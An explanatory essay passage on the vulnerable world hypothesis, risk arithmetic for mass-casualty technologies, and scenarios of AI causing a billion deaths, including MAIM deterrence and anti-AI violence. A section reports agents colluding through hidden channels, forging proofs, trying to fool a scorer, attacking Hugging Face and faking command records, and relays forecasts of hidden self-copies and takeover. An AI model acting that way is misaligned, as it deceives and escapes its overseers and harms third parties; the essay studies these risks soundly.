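In this story, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the expelled students and professors wonder why, and some of them work out the method. Foreign scientists discover it independently. After the first cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, search homes and execute people who hide the materials. Bostrom called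 this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb, and people rediscover the method if civilisation recovers.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's fuller wording, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He meant a world with the following features:

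- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- Governments have no dependable way to solve global problems that require them to cooperate.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The danger depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm it does. Bostrom imagined a world where a team of five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. He thought civilisation would probably fall within a few years if such a team could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release.

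One person could kill billions with the disease, as with the lever that Soddy thought could destroy the earth. A very easy bomb would be more like the one in Wells's handbag, which could wreck half a city, so killing billions would take many bombers, though they would not have to coordinate. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Today that would be more than 8,300 people. If each killed 120,000, fewer than died at Hiroshima, the total would be about a billion.

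Some of Bostrom's other black balls could kill without anyone intending it. One is a climate so sensitive that ordinary use of fossil fuels would warm the world by 15 or 20 °C. Another is an experiment with an unsuspected result. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom observed that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

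### Is there a black ball?

Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposed a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if it governs itself no better than it does now. Nielsen thinks most scientists assume this without arguing for it, as he did for most of his life.

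One argument for a friendly world, similar to Rutherford's reply to the fear of blowing up the universe, is that if a simple arrangement of matter could destroy the Earth, it would have arisen naturally by now. Nielsen answered that there are so many possible arrangements that billions of years of chance have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Scientists who understand what they are looking for can search far more efficiently.

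Nielsen also imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, since carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to strip oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. This would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they learned enough chemistry to do it. Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only needs to be possible in principle. It doesn't show that our civilisation is vulnerable, only that a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it.

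Nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might invent. Drawing a black ball would show that the urn contained one, perhaps too late to be useful, but never having drawn one would not show that the remaining balls are safe. Nielsen also pointed out that the answer depends on more than physics. A germ is dangerous only if people lack immunity, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. The same invention could therefore be a black ball in one century and a grey one in another.

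### The arithmetic of many fingers

Suppose N people could each destroy civilisation, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. Each person then has a 1 − p chance of refraining. If they decide independently, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When this risk is small, it is very close to N × p.

In Torres's example, 500 people have doomsday buttons and each has a 1 percent chance of a slip per decade, so the risk of at least one slip in a decade is more than 99 percent. If each person's chance were a thousand times smaller, or 1 in 100,000, the risk would be 1 − 0.99999^500, or about 0.5 percent. But if the number of people with a button also grew a thousandfold, to 500,000, that would cancel the gain and return the risk to 99 percent.

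The security expert Bruce Schneier used similar reasoning against Pinker's optimism about violence. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he accepted that the average person had become less violent, but argued that the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. He wrote that as more people become able to destroy everyone, it becomes almost certain that one of them will. That follows only if p does not fall as N rises. A society that gave a dangerous tool to ten times as many people but screened them ten times as well would face the same risk.

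### Sotos's model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a doctor in the California National Guard, used this arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation lasts. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them uses those means in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), which falls to one half after about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

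Sotos set E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how many people might one day be able to misuse biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for scientific articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found 1,555,661 author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on at least five articles. The table shows how many years it would take, under his formula, for the chance that civilisation has ended to reach 50 percent.

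| People able to act | Each has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 690 years | 6,900 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 390 years | 3,900 years |
| 1.56 million | 4.5 years | 45 years | 450 years |

Serious danger begins much sooner than these times suggest. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing disaster, civilisation has even odds of lasting 690 years, but it also has a 1 percent chance of disaster within ten years. If E grew by 1 percent a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

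Sotos worried most about a future in which hospitals routinely use engineered viruses to treat cancer. If the whole world had as many hospitals per person as the European Union, about a million staff might do such work. The risk of a catastrophe would stay below 1 percent over ten years only if each of them had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one in any given year. Sotos thought this might be impossible given human nature. He also suggested that biotechnology might explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. If a million people in each civilisation were able to cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so every year, only one civilisation in 10^24 would survive for 56,000 years.

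### Testing the assumptions

Sotos assumed that P is the same for everyone and never changes. He argued that letting it vary around an average would only shorten the survival times. This is right if some people within a civilisation are more dangerous than others, but wrong if we do not know how dangerous the civilisation is as a whole. If 180,000 people each have a P of 1 in 10 million per year, the median survival time is 39 years. If P is instead equally likely to be zero for everyone or 1 in 5 million for everyone, the average is the same, but half of such civilisations would never be attacked from within, so the chance of survival would never fall below 50 percent.

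The same point weakens his explanation for why we have found no sign of other civilisations. If one civilisation in a thousand found a way to make itself safe, about one in a thousand would survive this danger however much time passed. His figure of one in 10^24 requires almost every civilisation to stay vulnerable.

He also assumed that people act independently. Real attackers imitate one another and respond to the same events, so their attacks cluster. How this affects the risk depends on how many attacks a catastrophe requires. If one attack is enough, clustering lowers the risk. If Torres's 500 people always acted together, their combined risk would be 1 percent per decade instead of 99 percent. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of attacks, as with easy nuclear bombs, imitation raises the risk, because others would learn from the first city's destruction what they could do.

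The model leaves out failed attempts, such as Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use germs as weapons. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the risk would fall roughly a thousandfold. Sotos can leave out failure because he defines E as the number of people who can both make a weapon and deliver it. But under that definition, he cannot estimate E by counting everyone who has published on genetic techniques. He acknowledged that far fewer people were engineering organisms, and treated the published researchers as a pool of skilled people whom a few new inventions might make dangerous. His short survival times therefore apply to a world that already has those inventions, and he offered no evidence of when, or whether, anyone will make them.

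If an attack killed a million people rather than billions, governments would restrict materials, watch laboratories and prepare defences, so the chance of a later attack succeeding might fall sharply. The model omits this effect because it assumes the weapon always works and ends at its first use.

### Will, skill and patience

Nobody has counted the people who would kill billions if they could, so Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a judgement. If exactly one person in a million had such a motive, a random group of 180,000 people would have a 16 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 1.56 million would have a 79 percent chance. But biologists are not a random sample. Years of training and close work with colleagues may exclude many unstable people, though someone might also train in biology in order to kill.

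The record of biological attacks is too short to show whether someone would try to end civilisation. If none of 180,000 skilled people has tried in the past 25 years, that is 4.5 million person-years without an attempt, which is statistically consistent with any yearly chance up to about 1 in 1.5 million per person. At that upper limit, the chance that at least one of the 180,000 would try in a given year is about 11 percent. Most of them have also never had a weapon that could do it, so their past restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave with one.

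A few cases show that one person can have both skill and murderous intent. Kaczynski had a doctorate and continued his bombings for 17 years. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Neither man is known to have wanted to kill everyone. Someone who only wanted to bring down civilisation could also cause a gigadeath, though the biologist Kevin Esvelt told the 80,000 Hours podcast that such people differ greatly from those who want to kill everyone.

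In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker replied to warnings like Rees's by arguing that very few people have both the brilliance to carry out such an attack and the wish to do so, and that those few must also persist through setbacks and avoid the police. This is a good reason to reject the idea that every angry student could destroy the world, but it is a weaker reply to Rees. A large enough population will include some people with rare combinations of traits, and tools that reduce the skill required will increase the number who are both able and willing.

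Pinker also objected to the numbers themselves. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a probability such as 0.001 or 0.00001 mainly reflects how confident the person giving it feels. Vivid stories and the respect people give to prophets of doom push such figures upward. The criticism applies to Sotos's P, which he chose rather than measured, but it also means that nobody can claim to know that P is low enough. With 180,000 capable people, one value of P gives a median of 39 years and another gives 3,900, and nobody can distinguish between those two values from experience.

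Reducing the number of hostile people may help less than one would expect. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. Bostrom estimated that halving it might cut the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number could be anywhere from one to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the residual would make a difference in only about a tenth of cases. Otherwise, there would still be enough attackers, or there would already have been too few.

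### Does a powerful weapon need a crowd?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, which published Joy's essay, took the opposite view. He argued that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and that a larger group gives society more chances to prevent harm.

The history of the atomic bomb supports him. The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima had a crew of twelve, who killed about 140,000 people, or nearly 12,000 each. But the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, roughly one for every death. Russell's figure of three killers for a million deaths likewise leaves out everyone who designed and manufactured the drones.

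In Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World*, James Barrat, who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, doubted that an individual or small team could build a catastrophic AI system. He thought the work would be closer in scale to the Manhattan Project than to the insights of a lone genius. But the article adds that terrorists might obtain and alter a system others had built.

This exception is the main weakness in Kelly's argument. One person may be able to misuse a powerful technology that took many people to invent. Thousands of people designed and built the airliner that Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately flew into a mountain in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. A nuclear weapon is hard to misuse in this way because states guard it and each explosion needs another bomb. A recipe or a computer file is easier to steal, and anyone who has it can make more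 copies, while a disease reproduces without anyone's help.

Kelly is therefore probably right about weapons that need factories, rare materials or large crews, but he would be wrong about a weapon that one person could copy from published instructions using ordinary equipment. No such weapon able to kill a billion people is known to exist.

### Can defence keep up?

Forecasts about future attackers often leave out future defenders. The forum post *Consequences of increased ability to kill* warned that anyone able to travel around the solar system could push an asteroid towards the Earth. A commenter compared this to saying that Spartacus could have conquered Rome if he had used a tank. A company or government with the same technology as the attacker could push the asteroid away. Someone replied that the invention of nuclear weapons had not brought the ability to stop them.

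Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably shoot down a large missile attack, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation. That threat does not deter someone who wants to die or can't be identified, so the lack of a reliable defense matters more against lone attackers than against states.

Computer security is a more hopeful precedent. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that no attack has ever compromised every device on the internet, even though many people can write malicious software and plenty of them want to do harm. Devices differ, and companies can send out fixes within hours. Human bodies also differ, which may leave some people resistant to a disease, but nobody can treat billions of people that quickly.

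Sotos gave several reasons why defence against engineered diseases might lag. Doctors would have to detect the attack and identify the germ. Researchers would have to develop and test a remedy, and factories might have to make billions of doses. If cases doubled every week and nobody took precautions, an outbreak would grow from 1,000 cases to a billion in about 20 weeks, while the first covid-19 vaccines took most of a year. Governments would also have to recognise the danger in time and decide to act.

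His claim that danger could last a million years is less convincing. He supposed that life might have a million weaknesses and that each would take a year to protect, but some defences work against many diseases at once. Good masks and clean indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of many airborne germs, including unidentified ones. They would do less against diseases spread through food, insects or touch, so a skilled attacker might look for a way round them.

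Defences can also give insiders new ways to cause harm. After the September 11 attacks, airlines fitted strong locks to cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz used one to lock out his captain before deliberately crashing the plane. Similarly, a laboratory that stores dangerous germs to develop vaccines gives its staff access to them.

The hardest case for defenders is a surprise. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt repeats a saying from computer security that any system vulnerable to accidents is helpless against deliberate attack. Bostrom imagined a leading laboratory publishing a discovery and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond, so he considered building constant surveillance in advance. Masks already in people's homes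 and filters already running in their buildings might help in those first days, before researchers could design a vaccine.

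## Could artificial intelligence start such a war or do the killing itself?

AI might lead to mass killing whether or not anyone intends it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It includes a short story for each of its five categories.

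| Who means to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and come to dominate the economy and elections. Solar panels replace farms because they pay better, and people starve. |
| States | Governments program fleets of drones to answer any crossing of a border. Each automatic reply sets off another until the whole world is at war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a disease and keeps a vaccine for its staff as a bargaining chip. |
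| Individuals | People who want humanity to die rehearse their attack in a simulated world until they have removed every flaw. |
| An AI system | A social media AI bribes an employee for a copy of a more capable system. The two seize the internet, win a world war with human allies, and later use the remaining people as raw material. |

Critch and Tsimerman defined the five cases so that together they cover every possibility, but this does not make any of the stories likely. They also count a killing as intentional if the killers meant to kill only some people and the violence spread. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government in it wanted to destroy humanity.

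In three of the stories, people fight each other before humanity goes extinct, and any of those wars could kill more than a billion people without causing extinction. The last story divides humanity as de Garis did, into those who accept rule by machines and those who resist it, but its war begins after the machines can take power rather than before.

### Bombing a rival's computers

A government might believe that the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, could disarm every other country for good. It would then face the same deadline as de Garis's Terrans, because if it waited too long, it might never be able to stop its rival. It might also fear that the rival would lose control of the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both fears as possible motives for sabotage.

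Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for using force to stop AI training. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems, binding even on countries that had not agreed to it. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and wanted governments to enforce a treaty.

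Whether such a raid would save lives depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Suppose the raid had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed five billion people. It would kill 250 million people on average, so it would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 3 percentage points to save more people than it killed. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so by his estimate the raid would easily meet that threshold. Someone who put the danger at 2 percent could not justify the raid on these numbers, even if it removed the danger entirely. The benefit would be smaller if the other country could rebuild within a year or two.

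In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of such attacks might keep the peace. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises the idea as preventive sabotage by rivals in response to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could escalate from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to missile strikes on data centres or power stations. If every government expected this, none would make such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build them far from cities.

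Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. But a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce ordinary office software. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on prevention. A saboteur therefore has to act before the danger is certain, and may strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

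Sabotaging AI projects may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Governments would lose early, covert options that might let them settle a dispute before anyone died.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, replies that superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, and that clear rules could make sabotage less likely to escalate. The first point is persuasive, but it supports the forecast that states would attack one another's projects more than the hope that they would stop at sabotage.

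States have bombed weapons projects before. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither raid led to a wider war, but Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. No state is known to have bombed a data centre to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Such an attack would kill a billion people only if it escalated into a nuclear war in which hundreds of warheads hit cities.

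Machines could speed up that growth. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five AI models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. The models dated from 2023 or earlier and nobody had prepared them for the job, so the experiment is poor evidence about current systems. It is still a reason to keep people in charge of automatic responses like the one that destroys the world in Critch and Tsimerman's drone story.

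### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to fight over superintelligence, have begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under President Trump shortly before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, although Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails.

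At the September summit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government's announcement of an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title did not commit either side to discussing machines that surpass humans.

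*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting.

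A warning channel could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. The channel would help much less if one country was about to build something the other found intolerable. Neither government has announced a limit on what it may build or a way for the other to inspect its data centres, and the two would have to agree on what superintelligence is before they could agree on a red line around it.

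### How much of de Garis's war has begun?

In de Garis's sequence, alarm about clever machines produces political parties, then sabotage, then assassinations, and finally a first strike.

Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that 52 percent of Americans worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until scientists could show it was safe. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. Although a campaigning group chose the questions, such a lopsided result fits de Garis's guess of a Terran majority better than it fits the even votes in his lecture halls. However, many of the 64 percent do not fully share the Terran position, because they would accept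 superhuman AI once it had been shown to be safe.

No large party has formed on either side, but rival political funds have. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, to support politicians who oppose strict AI rules. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, then started a competing effort called Public First. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored a bill that year to make developers submit advanced systems for government testing before release. Each side of the AI dispute has supporters in both parties, which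 makes it harder for either side to take control of a government.

Sabotage has begun on a small scale. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. That month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against American officials and arrests at public meetings. Much of the local opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, water and noise, so it is weak evidence that people are ready to fight over human survival.

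One attack fits de Garis's forecast closely. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters with a jug of kerosene. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) says he carried a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he had written about the danger AI posed to humanity. Nobody was hurt, but state prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. His parents said he had recently suffered a mental health crisis, according to *How a fiery attack on Sam Altman's home unfolded*.

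De Garis's Terrans would agree with the reasoning in that document, but they would need an organisation to act on it, and the main groups campaigning for a halt reject violence. PauseAI requires its volunteers to be peaceful and obey the law. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it had warned the police and the companies after he renounced nonviolence. Yudkowsky would have governments bomb data centres, but he opposes violence by individuals.

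After the attack on Altman's home, some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Experts interviewed by Combs (2026) in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* pointed instead to talk of AI as inevitable, which they thought could make people desperate. Both explanations are plausible, but there are too few cases to tell which is right.

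De Garis also expected the Cosmists to arm themselves. Companies and police have begun to monitor critics of AI. Krištopaitytė describes a system that Anthropic was developing to track activism against AI. In *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) describe a document they obtained, which shows that police searched social media for posts opposing data centres. This monitoring may push some peaceful critics towards secrecy, but it is far less than the arming de Garis expected.

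The later steps have not happened. Neither camp has a private army, and nobody has attempted a coup, a purge or a first strike over AI. American opponents of abortion had committed 11 murders, 42 bombings and about 200 arsons by 2022, according to the National Abortion Federation, without starting a civil war. Violence over AI would have to grow far beyond that level, and probably divide armed forces, before it could threaten a billion people.

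### The argument that AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect the machines to do the killing. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will end up pursuing.
2. Training produces drives that lead to good results during training but not necessarily afterwards. Evolution favoured people who had children, and people then invented contraception.
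3. A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to work its way round obstacles. It will therefore act as if it wants things, whether or not it feels anything.
4. Almost any goal, pursued far enough, leaves no room for people. They use land and energy, and they might switch the system off or build a rival to it.
5. A superintelligence would win the conflict. A beginner cannot predict which moves a chess champion will make, but can predict who will win.
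6. Humanity gets only one attempt. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems must also work on the first system able to kill everyone.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a similar story with dates. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research. In late 2027 its staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, but a committee narrowly votes to keep using it because China is only months behind. The system designs a successor that serves its own aims, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces. It then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and both countries accept a jointly built system that is meant to keep the peace. Robot factories multiply until the machines no longer need people. In 2030 the joint system releases biological weapons, and drones hunt down the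 survivors.

In this ending, the machines prevent a war between the United States and China, then kill people afterwards. In the scenario's second ending, the committee votes to slow down, the company builds safer systems, and humanity survives. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore differ from Yudkowsky and Soares, who think no company now knows how to build a superintelligence that would spare people.

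### What sceptics reply

The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk seriously, objected to the second and sixth steps in a 2025 review of the book. He argued that developers can test a system, look inside it and retrain it, unlike evolution, which could not foresee contraception or examine what it had produced. A system whose goals were slightly wrong might also prefer a bargain to a war. And if abilities grow gradually, weaker systems will misbehave first, so people can learn from them. This last argument depends on how fast abilities grow and how companies respond to warnings. In *AI 2027*, the staff receive a warning, but the committee ignores it.

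Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He says humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, which machines did not. This is a good argument against the scenario in the *Terminator* films, but it does not address the fourth step, in which the machine removes people because they are in the way of some other goal.

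In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a clever system can do little harm without money, equipment and permission to act, which people can withhold. They expect organisations to hand over dangerous work slowly, as happened with earlier technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could get past such limits by persuading or tricking people. In *AI 2027*, the AI has little need to do this because governments that fear one another give it control of their armed forces.

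In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They judged that this would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out. The AI would need a goal of causing extinction, control of key physical equipment, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after humans were gone.

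Killing a billion people would require less than causing extinction, because a system would not have to aim at extinction or survive the result. If it started a nuclear war while pursuing some other goal, it might destroy the power stations that kept it running. A far-sighted system would have reason to avoid such a war until robots could replace its human workers, but a reckless or badly informed one might not avoid it. RAND's reasons for doubting extinction are therefore much weaker reasons to doubt a gigadeath.

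### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Unknown to the people who set the exercises, some were impossible. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the following sequence:

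1. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.
2. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the proof for any exercise.
3. They believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.
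4. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.
5. Some learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. About 7 percent of the records that the investigators examined contained such fakes, all of them small tests.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and they joined it anyway. This is strong evidence for the third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that capable systems will get around obstacles, including those people put there on purpose. It is also evidence against the idea that AI systems need human direction to cooperate on a large scale.

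The evidence on survival is more surprising, because many agents treated their own runs as expendable, whereas these arguments often feature a machine that fights to stay switched on. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the others. This offers little comfort, since a group whose members will sacrifice themselves may be harder to stop.

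Nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were trying to fool the scorer. But METR did not examine whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The lack of intent to kill does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to die as a side effect of an AI pursuing other goals.

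The agents had nothing close to the means to kill billions of people. They broke into computers but controlled no weapons, factories or laboratories. They found no general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, although the check they anticipated did not exist. The attack faded as many of their runs ended and Hugging Face cut off their access. Throughout, they relied on machines that people owned and could switch off.

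OpenAI limited what the investigators could learn. It chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details, though they said they had noted any removal important to their conclusions. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI has said that break-ins to its own systems continued after the period the investigators studied. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

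In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company within another six months, by about the end of February 2027. They might then weaken the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company's research. Once governments and armies depended on those models, the agents could seize power by force.

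One reader of her essay questioned the speed, listing possible ways to take over, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear threats, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Another questioned the interpretation, suggesting that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task and that hiding information had become useful for that. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they expect the trouble to start this way.

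Cotra's forecast is a sequence of about six events. If each had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of under 2 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 26 percent. Nobody has measured these chances, and people could stop the sequence by discovering the hidden copy early. Even a completed takeover would not necessarily kill a billion people, because the agents would also need a reason to kill them or a goal that made their deaths a side effect.

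## How likely do surveys and forecasts say it is?

Few people have published a probability for a billion deaths. Most estimates concern human extinction, and many of the rest concern disasters with hundreds of times fewer deaths. The clearest exception is a 2008 questionnaire.

### The Oxford survey

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. They asked separately about a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median (middle) answers. The last column divides the extinction figure by the figure for a billion deaths.

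| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction as a share of the billion-death figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
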